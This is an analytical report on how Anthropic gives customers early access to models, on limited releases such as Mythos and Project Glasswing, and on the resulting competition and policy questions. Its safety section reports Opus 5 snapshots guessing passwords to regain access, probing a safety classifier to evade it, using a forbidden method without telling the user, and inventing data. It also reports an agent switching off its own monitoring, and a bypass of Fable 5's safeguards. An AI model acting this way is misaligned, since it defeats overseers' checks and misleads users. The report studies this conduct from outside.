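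There is more evidence of access weeks before a launch, but it is weaker. Honeycomb implies at least 16 days for Opus 5, and Marshmallow or Melon at least 29 for Opus 5.5, if these are the same models. A third lead concerns Fable 5.2. On 19 October 2026, Palazzolo's *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*, in the technology news site The Information, reported that Anthropic was about to release a model with better reasoning and intuition. EconoTimes' *User Says Unreleased Anthropic Model May Infer Intent From Brief Requests* (2026) adds that the report came from someone who had used the model and who described possible uses in coding and investing. Fable 5.2 launched 21 days later, and these uses loosely match those recommended on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which are coding, finance and the sciences. The person may also have been an Anthropic employee,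 in which case the report is not evidence of customer access.

Alberti says his engineers at Cognition usually spend "weeks" arguing over whether a model with better scores is really better. They could do much of that after a launch, though.

| Model | Launch | First evidence of outside access | Gap in days | Exact or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Rakuten's seven-hour run, which Goldman and Nolan reported on launch day | 1 | Minimum |
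| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | None with a date | Unknown | Neither |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Access "days" before launch, according to Anthropic | 2 | Minimum |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Stripe's one-day migration | 1 | Minimum |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | A customer's weekend of testing, 18 July at the latest | 6 | Minimum |
| Claude Opus 5, if it was Honeycomb | 24 July 2026 | Listing in Cursor, 8 July | 16 | Minimum; identity unconfirmed |
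| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | A tester's migration in less than a day | 1 | Minimum |
| Claude Opus 5.5, if it was Marshmallow or Melon | 22 September 2026 | Names in the API, reported 24 August | 29 | Minimum; identity unconfirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.2, if it was the model in the October report | 9 November 2026 | A user's account, reported 19 October | 21 | Minimum; identity and user unconfirmed |

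No gap in the table is exact. Those of one or two days are minimums based on the length of a test, and the true figures are likely to be higher. "Days" and "weeks" may both be right, since Anthropic could give one or two close partners access some weeks before a launch and admit the larger group, from which it draws its published testimonials, in the last week. Anthropic says in its system card for Opus 5 that it shared "snapshots" with outside pilot users, and the plural fits a test that ran long enough for the model to change. If the longer estimates are correct, some customers have had new models for longer than METR, whose evaluators had ten business days with Opus 5.5.

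### What the feedback changes

Anthropic claims that its testers' honest assessments "directly shape" the version it releases. Arruda supports this, calling Shopify a partner in development and saying that when his team reports a problem, "Anthropic listens and iterates". Neither he nor Anthropic names a change that resulted from this feedback.

Before a launch, Anthropic could choose between snapshots on its testers' advice, postpone the release, or adjust the safeguards and default settings around the model. Substantial retraining in the last few days seems much less likely, since Anthropic would then have to repeat at least some of its safety tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) tells developers to request the model as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. If the digits are the date of the snapshot, Anthropic had fixed the model by 1 November, 23 days before the launch. In that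 case, a customer who joined in the final week could have influenced whether Anthropic released that snapshot, but could not have changed it.

The system card for Opus 5 is the best evidence of what testers say. Anthropic collected comments from its own staff and from outside pilot users, who are presumably the early-access customers. The pilot users reported that the model made overconfident claims and then retracted them, sometimes invented data, sometimes did less than they had asked, and could do worse when set to think harder.

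The problems behind these complaints remained at launch. In the same document, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, and says that it invents facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8. The model's tone had evidently improved during development, since Anthropic's staff found it condescending especially in earlier snapshots, but the company's automated tests still found it slightly more condescending than its predecessor. It is unknown whether the complaints caused the improvement.

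Anthropic may have played down the complaints at first. It asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the system card's alignment section with internal company discussions. Mythos 5 concluded that the part on pilot use understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the draft.

The launch announcement gives a very different impression. All two dozen of its customer reports are favourable, and one praises the model's efficiency at higher effort levels, where other users had seen it do worse. Both observations can be true of different tasks, but the system card is a better starting point for a reader who wants to know what customers told Anthropic.

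The testing is still useful because early-access customers bring bugs with a known history, their own benchmarks and experts who know what a good answer looks like, all of which Anthropic would struggle to assemble itself. Their private comments are probably franker than their public ones. A company that wants to keep its early access has a motive to praise a model in Anthropic's publicity, but a stronger one to report faults beforehand, since its own users will run into them on launch day.

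### Safety problems, and who finds them

The published benefits of early access nearly all concern performance. None of the accounts of these launches describes a customer finding a dangerous behaviour that Anthropic had missed. For Opus 5, Anthropic searched the pilot users' comments for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the model's developers intended. It reports that misalignment was not a major theme and that nothing in the comments was wholly new. The invented data is the nearest exception, since it is a failure of honesty as well as quality and could do real harm in medicine or law, but Anthropic already knew of the problem from earlier models.

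Anthropic found the more alarming incidents by monitoring internal use and evaluations. After a service accidentally logged out an unfinished snapshot of Opus 5, the model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. In another case, a safety classifier wrongly blocked the model's code, and the model ran the classifier itself to work out what had triggered it and how to get around it. A nearly finished version used a forbidden method to open a web page and did not tell the user.

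Early-access customers would have had trouble finding attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions, which Anthropic saw in fewer than 0.01% of the answers it monitored. At a rate of one in 10,000, a customer who collected 1,000 answers would have about a one in ten chance of getting at least one case, and would still have to notice it. Cursor might collect enough answers to find one, but a handful of Harvey's lawyers could easily use the model for a week and see none.

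Anthropic's defenders can reasonably reply that customers are not there to test safety, because others do that. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5's ability to attack computer networks and examined its alignment. Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's own checks are on a scale no customer could match, and for Opus 5 they included about 3,200 simulated investigations and an automated review of roughly 1.5 million training episodes. The company also keeps checking for problems after release. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved the websites of American government agencies. Anthropic's staff found the cases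 through testing and internal use, and judged the practical effects minimal.

The reply describes a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves a gap. Customers use a model in live settings that safety testers mostly simulate, so they may see behaviour that nobody else has seen, and they judge it by different standards. Arruda was delighted when Opus 4.6 added things he had not requested. The Opus 5 system card lists scope creep, the habit of adding unrequested changes, among the faults Anthropic found in training. The customer whose monitoring agent ran on Opus 5 was pleased that the agent decided a warning was harmless and "retired its monitoring queries on its own". The agent may well have been right, but a safety evaluator would still want to know how often it switches off a check that was needed, which a satisfied customer has little reason to ask.

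Anthropic could close part of this gap by also running its automated monitoring over customers' traffic, without relying on them to notice anything. The monitoring results in the Opus 5 system card cover internal traffic and some evaluations, but Anthropic gives no equivalent figures for the outside companies that had the model at the time.

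## Who gets early access and who does not

A company may receive early access because it is good at finding faults, because it spends a lot on Claude, or because Anthropic does not see it as a rival. Early access is close to product testing when Anthropic chooses customers for the faults they can find. If it chooses them for their spending, early access is more like a first delivery to favoured buyers, and it is harder to argue that Anthropic has not yet deployed the model.

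### Skill, spending and shares

Anthropic's public accounts of early access mostly cover what the testers did, with little about why it invited them. In 2023 it wrote that it had chosen its partners with care, which doesn't explain how it chose them. Outsiders have to infer its reasons from the companies it invites and from a well-documented case of one it shut out.

The invitations are consistent with a search for skilled testers, since Harvey and Cognition have their own benchmarks and Shopify's engineers usually have complaints. A company that wanted only praise would not keep inviting them, except perhaps to keep a large customer happy.

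Choosing early-access customers by spending could produce much the same list as choosing them by how many faults they find. A coding-tool company that calls Claude all day will find more faults than an occasional user and will also pay a larger bill. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two biggest customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025. The prospectus does not name them. Amazon and Google together handled 47% of sales that year. At least one of them must therefore have handled far more than 12%, so Anthropic was evidently not counting the cloud providers as customers. The two biggest customers were probably companies that use Claude or build on it, and a coding-tool company is a natural candidate.

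Revenue was less concentrated in 2026, when the five biggest customers provided about 25% of it and none provided more than 10%. McEachran says these figures cover January to September, though the filing's other published figures stop at the end of June. Anthropic still expects to earn "a significant portion of our revenue from a limited number of customers". Because the customers aren't named, nobody outside the company can check whether the biggest ones are also the first to get new models.

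Some testers may also own part of Anthropic. In its filing, Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners", and Amazon, a long-standing investor, is probably among them. Amazon also resells Claude and makes Kiro, one of the coding products whose makers tested Opus 5 before its launch. It would qualify for early access as a tester, a buyer or a shareholder, so it is hard to tell from its inclusion which of these roles matters.

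### Windsurf

Windsurf's experience in 2025 is more informative, because Windsurf was willing to pay and could presumably find faults about as well as Cursor could.

Windsurf's software let programmers choose among models from several developers. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, Windsurf had no direct access to them, so it could not include them in its subscriptions. The American Bazaar reported that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access from the first day. Windsurf's users could still use Claude 4 through an API key that billed their own Anthropic accounts.

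Early in June, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would also end nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), a Windsurf post now published under Cognition's name, complained of less than a week's notice. Windsurf had some capacity from other companies that run Claude, but not enough to serve everyone immediately. It removed the Claude 3.x models from its free plan, except for users with their own API key, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to offer an alternative. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that "we wanted to pay them for the full capacity".

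Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude amid press reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic's spokesperson, Steve Mnich, told TechCrunch only that the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, confirmed that the reports about OpenAI were the main reason and gave limited computing capacity as another. He thought "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

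OpenAI never completed the purchase. Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf in July. On 16 July, 55 days after Sonnet 4 launched, all of Windsurf's paying users got direct access to the model, though free users still needed their own key. The product and its users were much the same as in June, but the prospective owner had changed, which fits Kaplan's explanation well. Anthropic was also working to add capacity from Amazon, so extra supply may have contributed.

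Kaplan's remark suggests that a company owned by a rival AI developer, or about to be, should not expect to buy Claude on ordinary terms. In practice the rule was narrower. GitHub Copilot seems to have had Claude 4 at launch, even though it belongs to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Anthropic apparently objected to selling to OpenAI itself but tolerated customers with close ties to it.

The dispute concerned access on and after launch day, not early access. But a company that cannot buy a model on launch day almost certainly was not testing it the week before, so the rule very probably applies to early access too.

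### Supplier and competitor

Anthropic introduced its own programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, three months before the Claude 4 launch. Since then, companies such as Cursor have been both customers and competitors of Anthropic. They buy Claude by the token and resell it inside software that a programmer could replace with Claude Code.

This gives Anthropic reason to keep Cursor supplied with the best Claude models, but also to want Cursor's users for itself. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that price rises at Cursor were driving business customers to Claude Code. When a customer makes that move, Anthropic gets the whole sale instead of only Cursor's payments for Claude. But Cursor's users can also switch to another developer's model without leaving Cursor, and then Anthropic gets nothing.

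The problem extends beyond programming. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) concerns Anthropic's tools for particular industries, which compete with tools that other companies have built on its models. A legal software company such as Harvey could find itself in Cursor's position. Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the October filing that it may "from time to time" compete with startups that build applications in "select categories". That wording is mild, since Claude Code already competes with several of the companies that test Anthropic's models.

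Some founders feel betrayed. *Партнер сегодня — конкурент завтра. Кремниевая долина решила прекратить фокусы Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a hostile Russian article whose title begins "Partner today, competitor tomorrow", mocks founders who trusted Anthropic with their secrets and were then left without a product. Early access gives founders some reason to worry, because a tester hands over its hardest bugs, its private benchmark results and its opinion of what its users need, all of which would help the Claude Code team. Anthropic could keep this feedback away from its product teams, but a tester has no way to check whether it does.

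Claude Code also has a head start over even the most favoured tester, because its team can presumably adapt it to a new model while Anthropic is using the model internally, well before Cursor gets access.

Anthropic now has a stronger financial reason to keep its customers supplied. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in computing, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Kahn's growth rates imply that this cost was close to 90 cents per dollar in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic cut off Windsurf. On average, then, turning away a customer would cost Anthropic far more profit now than it did in 2025.

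### The argument that selective access distorts competition

Windsurf wrote that it feared Anthropic's conduct would harm many in the industry besides itself. The complaint can be put as an argument:

1. Coding-tool companies need the newest Claude models to keep their customers.
2. A company that gets a model late loses customers whom it cannot easily win back.
3. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it gains when these companies fall behind.
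4. Anthropic alone decides who gets a model and when, and it uses that power to favour itself or its allies.
5. Therefore programmers end up with the tools that Anthropic favours, which may not be the best ones.

Some evidence suggests that companies need the newest models. Ronald Mannak, a startup founder, had been a Windsurf customer since late 2024. Within weeks of the Claude 4 launch he switched to Cursor, where he could use the new model more easily. He is only one customer, though, and Windsurf insisted that its value lay in its product and had never been limited to the model. It had an obvious motive to say so that week, but it did have Gemini to offer. By July 2026, according to Constantin, some firms were bypassing both Cursor and Claude Code, using open-source harnesses (the software that directs a model through a task) and cutting their AI coding bills by up to 97%.

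The harm from getting a model late depends on how late it is. In 55 days a programmer has time to notice that a model is missing, try a competitor and switch. Early access usually gives a head start of days, or perhaps weeks, which a company mostly uses to prepare its product for launch day. A company without it could still offer the new model at launch, in a rougher product, and improve that product soon afterwards. The argument is therefore plausible for an exclusion like Windsurf's but much weaker for early access alone.

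When a coding-tool company falls behind, the effect on Anthropic depends on what the company's users do. Anthropic gains if they move to Claude Code and loses nothing if they move to another tool that runs Claude, as Mannak did. It loses if they stay and switch from Claude to another model, which Windsurf encouraged by discounting Gemini.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that Anthropic withholds models to favour its own tool, Claude Code. If that were its aim, it would have started with close competitors such as Cursor and Devin, yet the makers of both tested Opus 5 before its launch. It cut off Windsurf because OpenAI was expected to buy it. Even so, any coding-tool company that considers selling itself to a rival model developer now risks losing Claude, which presumably lowers its sale price. Companies that depend on Anthropic for early access also have reason to be careful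 about criticising it in public, even if Anthropic never threatens them.

### Capacity, security and the freedom to choose

Anthropic relies on other companies' data centres and cannot always serve everyone who wants Claude. Its defenders can point first to this shortage of computing, which explains why some customer had to go without but not why that customer was Windsurf, which had offered to pay. Anthropic also decides how to divide the computing it has. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about four times what it spent on serving customers. Limited capacity is also a poor reason to refuse a company early access, since a trial by a few teams of engineers needs very little computing compared with a launch.

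The capacity defence should weaken further with time. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, according to Kahn, and owes much of that whether or not customers use it, so it needs buyers.

Security is a better reason to limit early access, and Anthropic restricts some models on security grounds for much longer than a few weeks. Each additional tester could leak an unreleased model, as happened when Honeycomb appeared in Cursor's menu. A rival's subsidiary could study a model before its launch or use its answers to train a competing one. But security does not explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to the Claude 3.x models, which had been on sale for months and were still available to Windsurf's users through their own API keys.

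Kaplan's defence was that a company need not sell to its competitors. Competition law in the United States and the European Union broadly allows this, with exceptions mainly for dominant companies. The Windsurf case is weak evidence that Anthropic is dominant, since Windsurf could immediately direct its users to Gemini. Many of Anthropic's customers can also leave it just as abruptly, but the risks are less equal. Windsurf had a few days to find new capacity for a large part of its service, whereas no single customer now provides more than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue.

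Longer contracts could reduce that imbalance. Anthropic has been offering business customers lower prices in return for non-cancellable multi-year commitments with a minimum spend. A customer that signs one will presumably want a promise of supply. If that promise included new models before their launch, early access would be part of what the customer had paid for, and Anthropic would find it hard to call that access a test.

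## Limited releases to selected organisations

Early access usually ends within weeks, when Anthropic launches the model and anyone can buy it. A limited release is announced but goes only to selected organisations, with no fixed date for wider access. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, gave it to about fifty organisations and said it had no plan to put it on general sale.

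### Four tests

To outsiders, a limited release looks much like early access, because in both cases a few chosen companies use a model that the public cannot buy. Four questions help to tell them apart.

Early access differs from a limited release partly in whether Anthropic has announced the model. Harvey and Shopify worked with Opus 4.6 before the public knew it existed, whereas Anthropic published a price and a system card for Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card was 244 pages long and was the first that Anthropic had published without making the model commercially available. Early-access customers are also preparing for a launch, even if they don't know the date, while members of a limited release may wait indefinitely for one.

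Another test is the purpose of the access. Shopify's engineers examined Opus 4.6 to find out how good it was, whereas the organisations with Mythos Preview used it to examine their own software. The last test is whether the customer may rely on the model in real work. Anthropic's terms discourage that for pre-release services, but a limited release would be pointless without it. This test is the weakest, because one early-access customer already had an agent built on Opus 5 in production when Anthropic launched the model.

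### The leak of March 2026

The public first heard of Anthropic's Mythos model through a leak. Fortune's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft blog post about the model. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company closed the store and blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing software.

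In the draft, Anthropic called Claude Mythos its most powerful model by far and placed it in a new tier above Opus. It said the model was expensive to run, not ready for general release and well ahead of every other model at cyberattack and defence. It therefore planned to begin by "releasing it in early access" to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own code before attackers had anything similar.

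A spokesperson confirmed that the model existed and said a "small group of early access customers" was testing it, calling this standard practice across the industry. The draft used the same term differently. The spokesperson was describing customers who helped Anthropic by trying out its model, as Harvey had done in February, while the draft described Anthropic giving customers a head start, which was not standard practice in March 2026.

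### Project Glasswing

Twelve days later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced the programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the network equipment maker Cisco; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

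Anthropic justified the programme by saying that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering, and could often write the attack as well. This ability can help defenders repair systems, but also help criminals break into them.

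As a condition of access, partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own foundational systems and in open-source code, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million generated. Testers rarely pay such rates, so the price is a good sign that Anthropic saw the partners as users of a finished tool.

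Anthropic said it did not release Mythos Preview to everyone because it lacked safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous requests. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. It aimed to eventually let all its customers use models of this class, though not Mythos Preview itself.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partner organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access. Anthropic said the first fifty or so partners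 had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

Anthropic also stated how it chose the members, which it has never done for early access. It said a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion is reasonable and harder to confuse with how much a customer spends. But Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot check how well it followed the criterion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

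### Unauthorised users

Within days of the April announcement, people Anthropic had not approved were using Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote on 23 April that a small group had gained access partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model continuously since the release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to EM360Tech, Anthropic had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems.

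The route led through one of Anthropic's suppliers, and no Glasswing member appears to have been at fault. A list of approved organisations therefore understates how many people can reach a model, because Anthropic and each of its customers also use contractors. Quadrupling the membership in June increased the number of those people too. Anthropic required each new member to meet its security requirements before getting access, which was sensible but would not have stopped this incident.

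A limited release still helps, because a handful of curious intruders poses much less danger than general sale would have. But Anthropic was relying on restricted access because it did not yet trust its safeguards to block dangerous requests, so an intruder would meet few further obstacles.

### One model under two names

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release of such a model. On 9 June it released one, describing its new safeguards in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) as robust enough for release to everyone. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Outside testers and Anthropic's staff had been trying to break the safeguards for weeks before the launch, so the safeguards existed on 2 June, but Anthropic had perhaps not finished judging them.

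Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different protections. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but its classifiers sent requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. They also rerouted suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Anthropic said this rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and planned to give some biologists access soon. It began keeping all customers' traffic on both models for 30 days to look for misuse.

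*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) loosely describes Fable 5 as a public version of the model that Anthropic had held back in April. The system card presents Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as configurations of a new model, and Mythos Preview itself never had a launch.

Fable 5 had ordinary early-access customers before 9 June, including Cursor, Cognition and GitHub. They tested it with safeguards on, and the Glasswing partners would soon use the same underlying model without some of those safeguards. Whether a company has early access or belongs to a limited release can therefore depend on the safeguards and the contract, even when the underlying model is the same.

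### Washington's list

The US government intervened three days after the launch. Headlines from the following weeks differ on which models were available and when, partly because journalists used "Mythos" for the whole model family. Anthropic's posts and the letters that reporters saw give a consistent order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Open to existing users of Mythos Preview |
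| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Government permits listed organisations |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls; some US organisations have access again |
| 1 July | Back on sale worldwide | Still limited to a set of US organisations |

The Commerce Department issued the order of 12 June, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, wherever that person lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it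 switched both models off for everybody. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models stayed on. Taken literally, that would include Mythos Preview, which the statement does not name.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the method made the model identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. According to Axios, the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. These accounts could both be true, since a company can respond poorly to a minor finding.

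On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, and to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". The article opens by saying that Anthropic's most powerful models were back online on a limited basis, but the letter kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The two weeks in the title of Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) are closer to the length of the Mythos 5 shutdown, since Fable 5 was off for 19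 days.

After 30 June, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It did not go back to choosing its own partners, and said it was coordinating with the government on admitting the rest of Glasswing, including the partners abroad. iClarified (2026) reported that the successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to a set of US organisations on 1 September. A European member that joined Glasswing in early June may have used Mythos 5 for three days and then waited months for it or its successor.

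Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wants a statutory process with clear technical grounds. The June order had neither, and the government did not publish it. The strongest argument for the government's role is that a private company was deciding which power grids, hospitals and allied agencies could get the best available defence. Lutnick's list moved part of that decision to an official who could change it without notice, and did not make the decision any more open.

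An executive order of 2 June had already set out a less strict arrangement, under which developers may voluntarily offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Anthropic has since promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that matter for national security, and to those models' safeguards. The agencies evaluate the models, so they are not early-access customers, but they may now see a model before many of its customers do.

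### From a partner list to an application form

More people used Mythos over the autumn, mostly because Anthropic found ways to let them benefit from it without talking to it. From 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the worst risk arises when a malicious user can steer the model directly. Someone who receives only suggested repairs cannot ask for an attack. DuckAssist had limited Claude in a similar way in 2023, when it let the public supply only a question. Under this arrangement, many more organisations use the model than have the kind of access that Glasswing partners have.

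On 6 October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access and takes applications from security teams. A parallel scheme for biologists was open by invitation to selected US organisations in September, according to R&D World, and by November researchers could apply.

On 9 November, Anthropic kept the June arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of the two programmes, and the terms on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page do not limit access to American organisations. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did.

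Mythos 5.2 is still a limited release, since Anthropic has announced it, restricts it to chosen organisations and has set no date for opening it to others. But access now resembles a licence for dangerous equipment more than a partnership. The public also gets most of the model's abilities through Fable, released on the same day, so Anthropic is withholding the version without safeguards.

### The testers of March

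The people who had Mythos before 7 April are harder to classify. The spokesperson's words suggest they were early-access customers, and the draft suggests they were the first defenders in a programme that had not yet been named.

| Test | Opus 5 testers, July | Mythos testers, March | Glasswing members, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had Anthropic announced the model? | No | No; it confirmed the model after a leak | Yes |
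| Did they expect a launch? | Yes | Unclear; the draft says it was not ready for one | No |
| What was the access for? | Trying out the model | Trying out the model, or securing code | Securing code |
| Could they use it in real work? | At least one did | Probably | Yes |

Anthropic said in its April announcement that many of the partners had already been using Mythos Preview "for several weeks". Even two weeks would mean they had the model by 24 March, before the spokesperson spoke to Fortune, so many of the Glasswing partners were very probably among the "early access customers". They also had results to report on 7 April, which suggests that they had been looking for flaws in their software all along. The announcement seems to have changed little for them apart from the publicity and the credits.

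Some of the March testers may have been ordinary customers trying the model on general coding, since the spokesperson described it as a general-purpose model. Anthropic may also not have decided by then to keep it off general sale permanently. Anthropic's Glasswing page still describes what members get as "early access to frontier AI", so its wording doesn't distinguish early access from a limited release. For the testers who became partners, though, "first members of a limited release" is the better description. They had the same model for the same purpose before and after the announcement, and no launch ended their access.

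Whether the March testers were part of Project Glasswing determines when Mythos Preview was first deployed, as Anthropic uses the word. In June the company wrote that Mythos 5 would "initially be deployed through Project Glasswing", so it counts giving a model to a limited group as deployment. If the March testers belonged to that group, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview some weeks before it published the 244-page system card describing the model's risks. If they were only early-access customers, the system card appeared with the release, as usual. The risk was the same in either case, because the same organisations had the same model.

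The question could come up again during Anthropic's current pause in general releases, because a company testing an unannounced model now has no launch to prepare for and is in much the same position as the March testers.

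## Deployment in the 2023 to 2025 scaling policies

The timing of many commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) depends on whether early access counts as deployment. The closed test with partners in 2022 predated the policy, so the question first arises with version 1.0, in September 2023. Anthropic worked under that version and then versions 2.0 to 2.2 until February 2026. These versions use the word "deployment" often but never define it, so readers have to infer its meaning from context.

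### Version 1.0

In version 1.0, Anthropic divided the dangers of a powerful model into two classes. Containment risks come from merely possessing the model, since someone could steal it or it might escape. Deployment risks come from "active use", and the policy's examples were harm by API users and misuse by people inside the company. Anthropic needed containment measures to store a model and deployment measures for its "internal/external use".

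Anthropic's wording for ASL-3 was broader still, applying the deployment measures to producing a model's outputs "(externally or internally)", as opposed to merely training or possessing the model. Under this wording, a model is deployed as soon as anyone uses it to produce outputs, which clearly includes a customer with early access.

Anthropic could not have followed that wording strictly, because one of the measures was red-teaming, and red-teamers cannot test a model that may not yet produce outputs. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model, and Anthropic expected to need many dozens of hours of it on each subject. Anthropic evidently meant something looser, because it set separate rules for internal use, including red-teaming and training. It would scan that use for misuse, keep logs for at least 30 days and watch them for abnormal activity. Version 1.0 therefore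 needs an unwritten exception for the testing required before deployment, and it is unclear whether a customer's trial falls under it.

Anthropic wrote one exception for outsiders, called tiered access. Under it, Anthropic could give a model with dangerous abilities to a few vetted users if their purpose was beneficial and inseparable from those abilities, and if Anthropic could supervise them. Its example was a small group of cancer researchers who need biological knowledge that could also do harm. Tiered access is close to the scheme Anthropic opened to biologists in 2026. The exception does not fit a coding-tool company, because its programmers don't need help with pathogens.

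Anthropic also promised to check that its contracts required distribution partners to follow the same safety measures it did, or similar ones. The promise covered partners "using or licensing" its models, so it could apply to a company like Cursor as well as a cloud provider. It applied whether or not a model had launched.

Under the emergency instructions, if Anthropic discovered that a deployed model was more dangerous than its tests had shown, it would "halt further deployment to new customers" and re-examine the existing ones. In this usage, deployment happens one customer at a time, so Anthropic deploys a model to its first early-access customer on the day that customer gets it.

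This made little practical difference. Goldman and Nolan reported that Anthropic had classified all its models at ASL-2 until May 2025. The ASL-2 deployment measures were mostly things Anthropic already did. It trained models to refuse harmful requests, enforced a usage policy, ran automated detection, and gave users a way to report problems. All of these can apply from a customer's first request. Only the model card, later called the system card, might come after early access began, and Anthropic set no date for it.

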